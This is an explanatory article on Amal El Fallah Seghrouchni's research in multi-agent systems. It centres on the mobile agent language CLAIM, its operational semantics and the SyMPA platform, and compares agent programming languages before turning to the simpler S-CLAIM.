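# Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni's work on multi-agent systems and agent programming

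## Who Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is and what agent programming means

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is a computer scientist at Sorbonne University in Paris who works on multi-agent systems. In her field, an agent is a program that acts on its own initiative as well as on request and exchanges messages with other agents. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact, often across several computers. Since the 1990s, she and her colleagues have studied how to write agents, how to let them move between computers while they run, and how to keep one agent's plans from interfering with another's.

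She received her doctorate in 1991 from Pierre and Marie Curie University, now part of Sorbonne University, and her habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research, in 2000 from Paris 13 University. According to WomenTech's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, an undated profile, she heads the multi-agent group, formed in 2006, at LIP6, Sorbonne's computer science laboratory. She has also been elected to the boards of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems and its European equivalent, EURAMAS. She was local chair of AAMAS, the field's main yearly conference, when it was held in Paris in 2014 with more than 800 participants. She was also Morocco's minister delegate for digital transition and administrative reform, the title given in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Africa Next Awards 2026* (2026). She handed the ministry to Ahmed Rahhou on 19 October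 2026, according to Hespress' *رحو يتولى قيادة وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

### The course of the research

The computer science bibliography dblp lists 26 journal articles and 142 conference and workshop papers by Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni up to March 2025. She wrote only two of these alone, an overview of multi-agent systems in 1997 and a paper on planning in 2004, and much of the rest with doctoral students.

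| Years | Subject | Main co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Coordinating the plans of several agents | Serge Haddad |
| 1999–2002 | Interaction protocols: rules for which message may follow which | Serge Haddad, Hamza Mazouzi |
| 2003–2007 | CLAIM, a language for agents that reason and move | Alexandru Suna |
| About 2010–2019 | Ambient intelligence: computing built into everyday surroundings that adapts to the people in them | Andrei Olaru, Adina Magda Florea, Ahmed-Chawki Chaouche, Jean-Michel Ilié, Arthur Casals |
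| 2011–2023 | Patrolling: dividing among agents a set of places that need repeated visits | Cyril Poulet, Vincent Corruble, Mehdi Othmani-Guibourg, Jean-Loup Farges |
| 2022–2025 | Machine learning on images, sound and signals; detecting and tracking drones | Raed Abu Zitar, Frédéric Barbaresco, Youssef Hmamouche |

Her research topics overlapped and recurred more than these dates suggest. She returned to planning in 2003 and 2004, applying it to simulated aircraft missions with Frédéric Marc and Irène Degirmenciyan-Cartault, and again from 2009 with Muhammad Adnan Hashmi. During the CLAIM years, she also began a long editorial partnership with Rafael Bordini, Mehdi Dastani and Jürgen Dix, which produced workshops and books on agent languages. CLAIM was also the subject of Suna's doctoral thesis, which LIP6 dates to 2005. A French paper on the language won a best-paper award in 2003 at JFSMA,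 the French-language multi-agent conference, according to SCAI's *EL FALLAH SEGHROUCHNI Amal*. With Patrick Taillibert and doctoral students including Caroline Chopinaud and Katia Potiron, she also worked on keeping multi-agent systems running through faults and on monitoring agents' behaviour.

El Fallah Seghrouchni was already working on machine learning in 2004, when she wrote with Alejandro Guerra-Hernández and Henry Soldano about agents that learn from experience. Her later work used neural networks. In 2018 she and her co-authors Othmani-Guibourg and Farges generated paths for patrolling agents with a recurrent neural network, a kind that processes sequences. By 2022 she was also publishing on neural networks for problems without agents, such as classifying underwater sounds, and in 2024 on decoding speech from brain recordings. Her drone work still involved multi-agent systems, and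 a 2024 demonstration ran camera-based drone detection and tracking inside a multi-agent framework.

### What makes a program an agent

Suppose three computers in different cities each hold an archive of satellite images, and an engineer wants every image that shows a certain bridge under water.

In ordinary object-oriented programming, each archive would be an object, which bundles data with the procedures that work on it, such as *search*. The object does nothing until another part of the program calls one of these procedures, which then runs immediately and returns its result.

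An archive agent decides whether to run its own code, whereas the caller decides whether an object's code runs. A search request arrives as a message and waits in a queue. When the agent takes up the message, its program checks circumstances such as whether the engineer is on the list of users and whether the disk is already busy. Depending on the answers, it runs the search, refuses, or forwards the request to another archive. The agent can also act without a request. If one of its goals is to keep the index up to date, it will start indexing when new pictures arrive.

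The difference between objects and agents is one of degree. If a programmer gives an ordinary object a message queue, its own thread (a line of execution that runs alongside the rest of the program) and a rule for refusing requests, the object is effectively an agent. Plenty of agent software is written this way in Java, an object-oriented language. The argument for special agent languages is that they provide these features ready-made, so the programmer can reason about them directly and doesn't have to rebuild them for each project.

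Adding a fourth agent that searches on the engineer's behalf creates a multi-agent system. No agent holds all the pictures or controls the others. The search agent sends its request to the three archives. One refuses. The second has no pictures of the bridge but replies that, according to its records, the third covers that region. The system can fail even when each agent is correct on its own. For example, if two archives each forward a request to the other and then wait for the answer, they will wait forever. Such failures are why researchers study interaction protocols and coordination as subjects in their own right.

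### Programming with beliefs, goals and intentions

Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, named agent-oriented programming around 1990 and described it in a 1993 article, along with a small language called AGENT0. The basic unit of a program is an agent, which the programmer describes by its beliefs, goals and abilities. Using these terms doesn't depend on whether a machine has a mind. A "belief" here is an entry in a store of information, which the program can add, look up or delete.

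An AGENT0 program consists mainly of commitment rules. Each rule has a condition on incoming messages, a condition on the agent's current beliefs, and an action the agent commits to if both conditions hold. For example, an archive agent might commit to running a search at ten o'clock if a registered user requests the search and the agent believes that the disk is free at that time. The interpreter repeatedly reads new messages, updates beliefs and commitments, and carries out any commitments that are due. Messages come in a few fixed types, such as informing, requesting and cancelling a request, so that the receiving program can distinguish information from requests.

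AGENT0 agents do what their rules commit them to, but they do not look for ways to reach a goal. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model adds this ability. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire because someone who has formed one sticks to it for a while instead of constantly weighing the alternatives. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this idea into a logic and a software design in the 1990s. In a BDI program, beliefs are the agent's information, which may be wrong or out of date. Desires are outcomes it should bring about, some of which may conflict. Intentions are the goals it has adopted and the plans it has chosen for them.

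The engineer's search agent shows why this is useful. Its goal is to have the pictures by noon, and it has adopted a plan to ask the first archive. The archive refuses. A program that consisted only of instructions would stop or return an error. The BDI agent drops the plan, keeps the goal, and picks another plan whose conditions its beliefs satisfy, such as asking the second archive. However, the designer must now decide how often the agent should reconsider. An agent that seldom reconsiders keeps asking for pictures that the engineer no longer needs, while one that reconsiders at every step may spend its time choosing and never finish a plan.

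El Fallah Seghrouchni came to agent programming through logic. In 1998 she and Philippe Balbiani published a short paper on a modal logic for the beliefs, desires and intentions of agents in a distributed environment. A modal logic adds operators such as "the agent believes that" to ordinary logic. Such a logic can state how an agent should behave, but a computer cannot run it directly. Seven years later, in *CLAIM and SyMPA*, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna complained that researchers had produced standards, concepts and modal languages for specifying multi-agent systems, while languages for programming them had remained "at an embryonic stage". They wanted a designer to be able to think in terms of agents and then write the program in the same terms.

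### Moving the program to the data

Suppose each archive holds 500 gigabytes of images and the engineer's connection carries 100 megabits per second. Copying one archive to the engineer's computer takes about eleven hours. If the search program is one megabyte, sending it to the archive takes less than a tenth of a second, and only the few pictures it finds have to come back. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna give this saving in network traffic as one reason for using mobile agents, which can move from one computer to another while running. They also expect systems of mobile agents to be more flexible and to grow more easily.

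When a mobile agent moves, it carries both its code and its current state. After searching the first archive, it brings a list of what it found to the second, so it can skip duplicates. It can also keep working while the engineer's computer is switched off.

However, a fixed search service at the archive would save just as much traffic if the archive's owner had foreseen the question. Mobility is useful when the question is new, or when the next step depends on what the last one found. The owner also has to let a stranger's program run on the archive's computer, so any serious design for mobile agents needs a way to control which agents may enter.

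Luca Cardelli and Andrew Gordon built a formal model around that idea of entering, the ambient calculus, in the late 1990s. Its basic unit is the ambient, a place with a name and a boundary. A place can contain running processes and also other places, as a building contains rooms. In the notation, `n[P]` is a place *n* in which process *P* runs, a vertical bar separates things that run side by side, and a full stop means "and then". Three operations change the nesting:

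- Enter: `n[in m.P | Q] | m[R]` becomes `m[n[P | Q] | R]`
- Exit: `m[n[out m.P | Q] | R]` becomes `n[P | Q] | m[R]`
- Open: `open n.P | n[Q]` becomes `P | Q`

For the engineer's agent, the first rule turns `search[in archive.look] | archive[images]` into `archive[search[look] | images]`. The search agent was beside the archive and is now inside it, with everything it carried, and its next action is to look. The rule applies only if the two places are side by side, so an agent outside a company's network must enter the network before it can enter a computer inside it. Cardelli and Gordon wanted this restriction because firewalls and administrative borders obstruct programs moving across the internet. Opening dissolves a boundary and releases its contents into the surrounding place.

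### What an operational semantics is for

The three rules above are a small example of an operational semantics, a set of rules that defines exactly how each step of a program changes its state. A programmer's manual explains a language in prose, which leaves some cases unspecified. For example, the search agent might ask an archive a question and move to another computer before the answer arrives. The manual may not specify whether the answer follows the agent, waits at the old address, or is lost. Two people who implement the language from the manual may choose differently, and the same program will then behave differently on their two systems, so the operational semantics has to specify what happens.

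Exact rules also make it possible to prove things about a system. A model checker, a program that works through the states a system can reach, can look for one in which two agents wait for each other forever. Type systems can rule out whole classes of error before a program runs. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna name both techniques as the purpose of giving CLAIM an operational semantics. They rightly describe the semantics itself as only a first step, because checking every state soon becomes impractical. Four agents with ten possible states each have 10,000 combinations, which a computer can check easily, but twenty such agents have 10<sup>20</sup>, and message queues of unlimited length remove any bound. In addition, a proof about the rules applies to the running system only if the software follows them. The two presented the rules for CLAIM in 2004, in *Programming Mobile Intelligent Agents*,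 and illustrated them with a practical example.

### The gap around 2003

By the early 2000s, there were languages for agents that reason and formal models of programs that move. In *S-CLAIM*, a talk on CLAIM's simplified successor, Benea (2012) described what each lacked. Agent-oriented languages such as AgentSpeak and 3APL let programmers develop intelligent agents but did not support mobility. The ambient calculus gave an exact model of mobile processes running side by side, but it could not represent intelligent agents.

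The second half of this overstates the case. Cardelli and Gordon showed that their calculus can encode a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, so in principle it can express any program, including a reasoning agent. But it has no built-in notion of knowledge or goals, so a programmer would have to build both out of nested places and messages, which nobody would want to do for a real application.

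There was also practical software for mobile agents. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna objected that most of it moved objects and processes, and that it offered collections of object-oriented classes in which the notion of an agent hardly appeared before the implementation stage. Some of the work on mobility was formally strong. In Mobile Maude, which extends the logic-based language Maude, objects carry their own code between locations and exchange messages. According to SRI's page *Mobile Maude*, the language gives strong assurances about their behaviour. But its two key notions are processes and mobile objects, and the page doesn't mention beliefs or goals.

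This account of the gap comes from people proposing a language of their own, and a sceptic could accept it and still ask why one language should do both jobs. A team could write the reasoning in AgentSpeak and leave the travelling to a separate library. The best reply is that a mobile agent's reasoning and travelling are hard to separate. The search agent goes to the third archive because it has learned that this archive covers the region, and once there it can do things it could not do before. If a library outside the language handles the move, the language's rules do not cover it, and no proof based on those rules can establish anything about where the agent goes.

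In *CLAIM*, first presented at a workshop in Melbourne in July 2003, El Fallah-Seghrouchni and Suna (2004) proposed merging the basic units of the two traditions. In their language, an agent is a bounded place that can contain other agents and move in and out of them, and it has its own knowledge, goals and capabilities.

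## Writing and moving agents in CLAIM

A CLAIM program is a set of agents arranged in trees, which may run on different computers. An agent that contains others is their parent, and they are its sub-agents. The designer describes each agent directly or writes a class from which running agents can create new ones. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna give every agent ten components in the rules that define the language. The examples below show the engineer's search agent just after it has entered the second archive.

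| Component | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A name no other agent has | `search` |
| Parent | The agent that now contains it | `archive2` |
| Knowledge | Facts about the world and about other agents' classes and capabilities | `covers(archive3, valley)` |
| Goals | Goals it has not started on | `thanked(archive1)` |
| Goals in progress | Goals it is working on | `found(bridge)` |
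| Message queue | Messages received, with their senders | `archive2 > welcome()` |
| Capabilities | Actions it can perform | `collect` |
| Running processes | What it is executing now | a query to `archive2` |
| Sub-agents | The agents inside it | none |
| Achieved effects | Results it has brought about | `searched(archive1)` |

The program text also records an agent's authority, which identifies its creator. The parent changes whenever the agent moves, but the authority stays the same. Hosts use the authority to decide what a visiting agent may do.

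### From a message to an action

Capabilities do most of the work. Each has a triggering message, a condition, a process to run and the effects it achieves, and the designer can leave out any of these except the process. An archive might have this one:

```
searchIndex {
  message = search(?subject);
  condition = hasKnowledge(disk(free));
  do { ?p = Java(Index.find(?subject)).send(engineer, pictures(?p)) }
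  effects = { searched(?subject); }
}
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. When `search(bridge)` reaches the front of the archive's queue, the interpreter looks for capabilities with a matching trigger, replaces `?subject` with `bridge` and tests the condition. If the disk is free, it runs the process and then adds `searched(bridge)` to the achieved effects. If several capabilities match, they run in parallel. A capability without a trigger runs whenever its condition holds.

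If the disk is busy, the interpreter deletes the message and changes nothing else. The engineer receives no refusal, and the archive doesn't try again. To avoid this, the programmer has to write another capability with the same trigger and the opposite condition. That capability could send a refusal or put the request back in the queue.

A few messages work without any capability. For example, `tell` adds a fact to the receiver's knowledge, so an agent accepts whatever others tell it unless its designer writes a capability that first checks how much to trust the sender.

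### From a goal back to a capability

An agent can also start from a goal and look for a capability whose effects include it. Suppose the search agent's goal is `found(bridge)`, and its capability `collect` has that effect but requires the third archive to have indexed its pictures of the bridge. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The search agent picks `collect` and finds that its condition is false, because `archive3` has not achieved `indexed(bridge)`.
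2. It moves `found(bridge)` to its goals in progress and sends `askEffect(indexed(bridge))` to `archive3`.
3. The archive adds the effect to its own goals, marked with the search agent's name, and looks for a capability that achieves it.
4. When it succeeds, it replies with `doneEffect(indexed(bridge))`. The condition of `collect` now holds.

If the missing effect had been one of its own, the search agent would have added it to its goals and worked on it first.

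The exchange has no message for failure, so if `archive3` has no capability that can index the pictures, the request stays on its list of goals and the search agent waits. None of the 22 rules that El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna published resumes a waiting goal once its condition holds. They mention that they left some rules out, and one that does this must be among them.

### Entering, leaving and opening

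CLAIM takes its operations for moving from the ambient calculus, the model of nested places described earlier, and adds permissions. This is the rule for `in`, by which agent *a* enters agent *b*:

```
⟨p, Sp⟩ ‖ ⟨a, p, in(b)⟩ ‖ ⟨b, p, allow-in(a), Sb⟩      with a and b both in Sp

becomes

⟨p, Sp − {a}⟩ ‖ ⟨a, b, 0⟩ ‖ ⟨b, p, 0, Sb ∪ {a}⟩
```

Each pair of angle brackets is an agent, and the rule lists only the relevant components: its name, parent, current process and set *S* of sub-agents. At the start, *p* contains both *a* and *b*, *a* is ready to enter *b*, and *b* is ready to admit it. In one step, *p* removes *a* from its sub-agents, *b* adds it to its own, and *b* becomes the parent of *a*. The zeros mean both processes have finished.

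The permission, here `allow-in(a)`, is a co-action: a step that the other agent has to take for the move to happen. Co-actions came from an earlier variant of the ambient calculus called safe ambients. In CLAIM, an agent can also name the agent to which it gives permission. The five operations need different permissions:

| Operation | Where the agents must be | Who must permit it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
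| `in(b)` | *a* and *b* have the same parent | *b* | *a* is inside *b* |
| `out(b)` | *a* is inside *b* | *b* | *a* is beside *b* |
| `move(b)` | Anywhere | *a*'s parent and *b* | *a* is inside *b* |
| `open(b)` | *b* is inside *a* | *b* | *b* dissolves into *a* |
| `acid` | *a* is inside a parent | The parent | *a* dissolves into its parent |

In a program, the three moving operations take an additional argument that determines whether the agent itself, a copy of it or only one of its processes moves.

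`move` drops the restriction that Cardelli and Gordon wanted, that a program must cross borders one at a time. Control therefore depends on permissions, which agents grant by default. An archive meant to keep strangers out is open to them until its programmer writes a refusal. If an agent is refused, its move stays pending until the other agent permits it.

In the ambient calculus, opening a place releases the processes and places nested inside it. In CLAIM, a parent that opens an agent also receives that agent's knowledge and capabilities. If the engineer's computer opens the returning search agent, for example, the computer can then search archives itself. The abstract of *Himalaya framework*, which has agents of the same design, calls this transfer a "kind of inheritance", although CLAIM's classes cannot inherit from one another as classes in object-oriented languages do. *Adaptive Mobile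 Multi-agent Systems* (Suna and El Fallah Seghrouchni, 2005) includes this transfer in its definition of an adaptive system, in which both the links between agents and the agents' contents can change while the program runs.

The rule doesn't transfer the opened agent's goals or unread messages, so an agent that asked it for an effect may wait for a `doneEffect` that never comes. After the two agents' capabilities are merged, a single request sets off two searches if both had a capability triggered by `search`.

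### A village that gathers resources

El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna illustrate CLAIM with a game modelled on *Age of Empires*. A prehistoric village must collect wood, stone and food from sites on several computers. A Creator agent represents the village and makes Seekers, which explore the sites, and Woodcutters, Miners and Hunters, which each gather one resource. The quantities and prices below are illustrative.

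1. The Creator starts with 100 units of each resource and sends itself the message `findSites()`. The capability this triggers asks every site for its name, waits a fixed time and sends the Creator `initSearch()`. Two sites, `north` and `south`, have answered by then.
2. `initSearch()` triggers a capability whose condition is a Java method that checks whether the village can afford a Seeker. One costs 20 food, which leaves 80. The Creator makes the Seeker, tells it the names of the sites and sends it `seek()`. Because agents handle messages in order of arrival, the Seeker knows the sites before it sets off.
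3. The Seeker calls a Java method to choose a site it hasn't visited, then runs `move(this, north)`. It cannot use `in`, because the site is in another tree. It learns that `north` holds 60 wood, 40 stone and 50 food, and asks the Creator for gatherers.
4. The Creator makes a Woodcutter, a Miner and a Hunter for 10 food each, which leaves 50. Each moves into the sub-agent of `north` that holds its resource, gathers everything there and carries it home. The village now has 160 wood, 140 stone and 100 food.
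5. Meanwhile, the Seeker has moved on to `south` and asked for gatherers again. If the first three are back, the Creator sends them out. If they are still away, it makes three more for another 30 food.

If the Creator had started with only 10 food, the condition in step 2 would have failed, and the interpreter would have followed the rule for deleting messages and removed `initSearch()`. The village would then never send out a Seeker, however much food it later acquired, unless some other capability repeated the message.

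The game demonstrates the syntax well but gives little reason to use mobile agents. The Creator exchanges messages with every site in step 1 and could have asked then what each one held. The agents also act only on messages, so the scenario does not use the goal cycle. The two authors timed the gathering under several strategies but printed none of the times.

### When an agent misses its destination

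If the village also contains a cart, a Hunter might be about to enter it with `in(cart)` just as the cart is about to leave with `out(village)`. If the Hunter acts first, the cart carries it out of the village. Otherwise, the cart leaves without the Hunter, which can no longer enter it. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna describe this kind of race and say that the two outcomes are equally likely, but their rules don't set these probabilities, which on real computers would depend on timing.

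They do guarantee that SyMPA, the Java platform that runs CLAIM agents, will reach one of the two outcomes and never a mixture. Their chapter on the platform in *Programming Multi-Agent Systems*, edited by Bordini, Dastani and colleagues (2005), gives the procedure. SyMPA checks that the two agents have the same parent, stops the entering agent from handling other moves and asks the target for permission. SyMPA stops the target from handling other moves only after it agrees. A cart that left after the check but before replying would no longer have the same parent as the entering agent. The guarantee therefore depends on SyMPA preventing any other change to the tree during a move, which the chapter says it does.

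The `in` of the Hunter that missed the cart stays pending, and so does everything after that `in` in the same sequence. The Hunter's other processes continue, so it can still answer messages. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna recognise that an agent may wait forever like this, but they decline to call it a deadlock, because the destination may later come near.

Their own definition doesn't support this in every case. They call a program deadlocked if it has not finished and no rule can change its state. Suppose the cart, once outside, has nothing left to do, and no other agent has a message, goal, process or capability that could start by itself. The program is then deadlocked by their definition. It has not finished, because the Hunter still has a process to run, and no rule can change its state, because none applies to the Hunter and no other agent can act to bring the cart back.

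They are right when another agent is still active and might send for the cart, because the program as a whole can then continue, although the Hunter may still wait forever. The rules describe a program without outside intervention, so the possibility that a user might start a new agent does not count as a way out of deadlock. If it did, no program would ever be deadlocked. The programmer faces the same practical difficulty whether or not the program counts as deadlocked, since the published rules contain no time limit after which an agent gives up a move.

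### Running the agents on SyMPA

Every computer connected to SyMPA runs an agent system, which compiles CLAIM programs, runs the agents, and handles their messages and moves. A central system keeps a register of all agents and computers.

To move an agent to another computer, SyMPA writes its current state out as text, in a format close to that of a CLAIM definition, then encrypts it and sends it. The destination reads the text and continues each CLAIM process from the point where it stopped, which is called strong migration. Java methods get only weak migration, so a method that was running at departure starts again from the beginning on arrival. If a method had just added 60 wood to the village's stores when the agent left, it could add the wood a second time. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna suggest letting all Java methods finish before the agent moves, which avoids the repetition but delays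 the move.

The sending computer keeps a copy of the agent on disk until the destination confirms that the agent has arrived, and sends it again if no confirmation comes. If the agent arrived and only the confirmation was lost, the destination has to recognise the second copy as a duplicate.

SyMPA's security mainly protects the host. An agent system looks up a visiting agent's authority and limits how many sub-agents the agent may create, how long it may run and which files it may read. Agents from unknown authorities get the fewest rights. If an agent tries a CLAIM action it has no right to, the system tells it to leave and destroys it if it has not left after a set time. Protecting the agent from the host is harder. SyMPA encrypts agents in transit and on disk, but a host has to read an agent's code and data to run it, so a dishonest host can read or change them too. In Bordini and colleagues'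 volume, Suna and El Fallah Seghrouchni admit that SyMPA could not prevent this and was not yet secure enough for really safe applications on the internet. They expect malicious hosts to be easy to detect because every host must register, but registration identifies a host without showing whether someone has altered its software.

El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna ran only small tests, with up to 30 agents on one computer and up to 10 computers, or at most 300 agents in total. They attribute the limit of 30 agents per computer to the window that SyMPA opened to monitor each agent. They expected much higher numbers without these windows, but report no test without them. Benea later listed the platform's heavy use of resources as one of CLAIM's drawbacks.

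The central system at first had trouble with large numbers of messages. After optimising it and adding fault-tolerance techniques, its designers found communication satisfactory, though they were still considering a decentralised design. The fault tolerance relies on standby copies of the central system. The active system regularly sends them its current records. If it stops sending them, the standby with the highest priority takes over using the last records it received, which lack any later changes. Only one central system is active at a time, so the standbys do not share its load.

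By 2005, CLAIM's designers and their colleagues had written several applications:

- translations of an airline reservation program from AGENT0 and a bolt-making scenario from AgentSpeak, neither with mobile agents
- a search for information across a network
- electronic markets that move between computers to find customers
- load balancing, developed with G. Klein, in which tasks move to less busy computers while they run
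- a network of digital libraries that can send a section to another computer when too many readers arrive
- a model of the coffee market in Veracruz, Mexico

These programs are good evidence that CLAIM can express a wide range of systems. The two authors compared only the platforms' security features, so their work doesn't establish whether CLAIM makes programs shorter, faster or more reliable than Java with a library for mobile agents does.

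### What the rules can verify

Because the rules determine every possible next step, a model checker could in principle detect the stranded Hunter in the cart example. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna were also building a proof system, with axioms corresponding to the rules, to show that a program turns given inputs into the intended outputs. In 2005 they were still studying whether it was sound (everything it proves is true under the rules) and complete (it can prove everything that is true under the rules).

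They had meanwhile defined when two programs are equivalent. Their test is stricter than the idea it starts from, which is that equivalent programs look the same to an outside observer. The agents must have the same names, parents, knowledge, goals and messages, and their processes may differ only in trivial ways, such as the order in which the programmer lists parallel processes. For example, two archives that always give the same answers would fail the test if one held an extra fact that it never used.

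Suna and El Fallah-Seghrouchni also worked on the semantics with Christophe Fouqueré and Patrick Baillot. Their two-page paper *Mobile Multi-Agent Systems* (2004) covers the language and its semantics. The 2004 conference paper *Programming Mobile Intelligent Agents* became a 21-page journal article in 2007 and kept the subtitle "An operational semantics".

The rules leave out calls to Java methods and to web services, which are programs that other computers offer over the internet. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna justify this by saying that such calls cannot change an agent's components. Their village seems to contradict this, because the Creator's stores of wood, stone and food are part of its knowledge, and they use Java methods to update these stores, among other tasks. The published rules could not make these updates, since they can add facts to an agent's knowledge but never remove them.

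Java methods also decide whether there is enough food for the Creator to make a new agent and which site the Seeker visits next. A model checker given only the CLAIM rules would have to consider every result these methods might return. It could prove that something never happens whatever they return, provided that the methods don't change the agents' components. But it would also report failures that cannot occur, such as a village creating Hunters without enough food.

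## Comparing agent languages, and redesigning CLAIM for phones and smart rooms

By 2005 CLAIM was one of many languages for programming agents, and teams had trouble choosing among them because designers described their systems in separate papers, each with its own terms and examples. El Fallah Seghrouchni, Rafael Bordini, Mehdi Dastani and Jürgen Dix edited two books, both called *Multi-Agent Programming*, to make the choice easier. The editors asked each system's team to write a chapter that followed a common plan and to answer the same list of questions.

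### Thirteen systems in two volumes

The first volume, *Multi-Agent Programming* (2005), covers seven systems. Four have roots in logic or in process algebra, the family of notations to which the ambient calculus belongs:

- Jason, which runs an extended version of AgentSpeak
- 3APL, a language for agents with beliefs, goals and plans
- IMPACT, which turns existing software into an agent by wrapping layers around it
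- CLAIM

The other three build on Java. JADE is a library for writing agents that exchange messages, Jadex adds beliefs and goals to it, and JACK is a commercial product that adds agent constructs to Java. Two more chapters describe applications. DEFACTO helps people and software agents respond to disasters together, and France Telecom's ARTIMIS converses with users in ordinary language.

In the second volume of *Multi-Agent Programming*, Bordini, Dastani and colleagues (2009) added six languages. They chose METATEM and IndiGolog for their part in the history of agent programming, and Brahms, JIAC and Agent Factory for their wide use in industry. They chose GOAL, a newer language, because it helps people understand the main concepts. These languages have little in common. METATEM directly executes statements of temporal logic, which describe how things must be now or later. IndiGolog lets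 the programmer leave some choices open, then searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task. Brahms, which NASA was using, grew out of simulations of how people work.

The second volume also has a part on development tools. One chapter presents a debugger that monitors a running system and uses its design documents to find errors. In a trial, developers with the debugger fixed more bugs and took less time.

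In both prefaces, the editors call their selection "a matter of taste". For the first book, they also required a working implementation that readers could download. In 2009 they wrote that they were already planning a third book, but it seems never to have appeared. dblp lists no such volume among El Fallah Seghrouchni's publications from 2010 to 2025. The closest entry is a three-page preface that the four editors wrote for a journal in 2011.

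### The same questions for every system

The list of questions in the 2005 volume has twenty headings, of which ten cover the language, eight the platform that runs it and two its applications. Some headings cover facts, such as whether agents can move, while others require judgement, such as how easy the language is to use. The table gives the main differences between the answers for CLAIM, Jason and JADE.

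| Question | CLAIM | Jason | JADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it describe an agent? | Knowledge, goals and capabilities | Beliefs, desires and intentions | A basic model that programmers can extend |
| Can agents move? | Yes, in the middle of a process, though Java methods restart | Not yet | Yes, once they reach a stable state |
| Does it have a formal semantics? | Yes | Yes, including its main extensions | Not applicable, since JADE is a Java library |
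| Does it support formal verification? | The semantics is a first step | Model checking for a restricted version, in development | No |
| What debugging tools does it have? | None | Step-by-step running and a viewer for agents' mental states | Several, including one that shows agents' messages |
| How many agents can it run? | 30 per computer in tests | No current figures | Thousands |
| How mature is it? | Prototype | Open source, with large changes between versions | Stable open-source release |
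| What have people built with it? | Electronic commerce, digital libraries | Coursework, social simulation, computer animation | Research and industrial systems |

CLAIM gives the programmer more ways to describe an agent than JADE does, but JADE has better support for running and repairing the finished program.

The engineer whose search agent visits image archives could use the answers to narrow the choice. The agent has to move, which rules out 3APL, JACK and, for now, Jason. It also has to choose among plans, and in JADE the programmer has to build that part. That leaves CLAIM, IMPACT and Jadex. A sceptic might have proposed something like Jadex instead of CLAIM, because it handles the reasoning and uses JADE for movement. Jadex's designers acknowledge that mobile agents cannot use some of its features, such as plans that run in their own thread. CLAIM avoids this limitation by making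 movement part of the language, but the engineer would be relying on a prototype without a debugger.

Nearly all the contributors answered about systems they had helped to design, which matters most where they were asked for judgements. All seven teams reported in some form that their system suited a wide range of applications, so their answers to that question don't help readers choose between the systems. On ease of use, the IMPACT and Jadex teams cited students who had successfully built agents. Jason's team offered the opinion that its core was the simplest and most elegant agent language in the literature. CLAIM's designers wrote that the applications already built with it proved it was easy to use. But they and their colleagues had built those applications, which are therefore weak evidence that newcomers would find it easy. Seven years later, a group that included El Fallah Seghrouchni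 called CLAIM's syntax complex and difficult to follow.

The numbers are hard to compare too. The 3APL team said one copy of its platform could run at most five agents efficiently, whereas the answer for JACK was thousands. The question didn't specify what the agents should be doing or on what kind of computer, and Jadex's designers pointed out that the computing resources needed depend heavily on how complex the agents are. The answers would be easier to compare if every team had programmed the same task. The Multi-Agent Contest, which the editors mention among their related activities, came closer to this because its entrants write agents for a shared scenario. Even there, the result depends on the programmers as well as the language.

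El Fallah Seghrouchni also co-wrote *A Survey of Programming Languages and Platforms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Bordini, Braubach and colleagues, 2006), which sorts languages by programming style. It distinguishes declarative languages, in which a program mainly states facts and rules, from imperative ones, in which it lists instructions. It classes CLAIM as declarative and Jason, 3APL and IMPACT as hybrids, which it describes as declarative languages with constructs for using outside imperative code. The boundary is loose, since CLAIM programs also call Java methods.

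The survey is more useful on why multi-agent systems were still hard to build. Programmers lacked specialised debuggers, struggled to implement a design in a particular language's constructs, and often didn't understand the agent-oriented approach well. Few teams had tried the languages in large industrial applications.

In his foreword to the 2009 volume, John-Jules Meyer, one of the designers of 3APL, doubted that any single language would be best for every situation and thought the choice would depend heavily on the application. El Fallah Seghrouchni's group was by then turning to an application that suited CLAIM's structure but required different software.

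### What S-CLAIM changed

With ambient intelligence, a lecture room might switch on its projector when the speaker is ready. People come and go with their phones, so the connected devices and the information each person needs keep changing.

CLAIM's trees of agents suit such places. If a student's agent is inside a room's agent, a program can treat the room as part of the student's current context. An earlier demonstration, Ao Dai, used such a tree to help people find their way around one floor of a building, according to AmIciTy's *Ambient Intelligence for the Collaborative Integration of Your Tasks*, a project page from Bucharest.

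In 2012 ten researchers in France, Romania and Japan, including El Fallah Seghrouchni, presented a simplified language called S-CLAIM, where the S stands for "Smart". In the talk, Benea said that CLAIM's syntax was difficult, that its platform needed too many resources, and that it couldn't run one application across different kinds of device.

For the syntax, the designers borrowed the style of Lisp, an old programming language in which every instruction is a list in parentheses that starts with the name of the operation. They also moved all algorithms out of the language. An S-CLAIM program contains only what is specific to agents, such as messages, knowledge and movement, and it calls functions written in Java or another language for everything else. In place of CLAIM's capabilities, an agent has behaviours of four kinds:

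- initial behaviours, which run when the agent is created
- reactive behaviours, which run when a message arrives
- cyclic behaviours, which repeat
- proactive behaviours, which pursue goals

To reduce the load on the computer, they replaced SyMPA with JADE, which handled messages, movement and the management of agents. Fabio Bellifemine of Telecom Italia had launched JADE in 2000, and its designers reported in 2005 that it ran on machines from servers to mobile phones. S-CLAIM therefore ran on a mature platform that other people maintained. But it may have lost CLAIM's strong migration, because JADE's designers also reported that it moved an agent only when the agent's execution had reached a stable state.

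JADE also largely addressed the third drawback. With an Android add-on, S-CLAIM agents could move between a PC and a phone. The designers used web services to connect agents with devices and programs that do not run agents. Other programs can call an agent's reactive behaviours as web services, and the agent can call outside services with an extended form of the instruction it uses to send messages.

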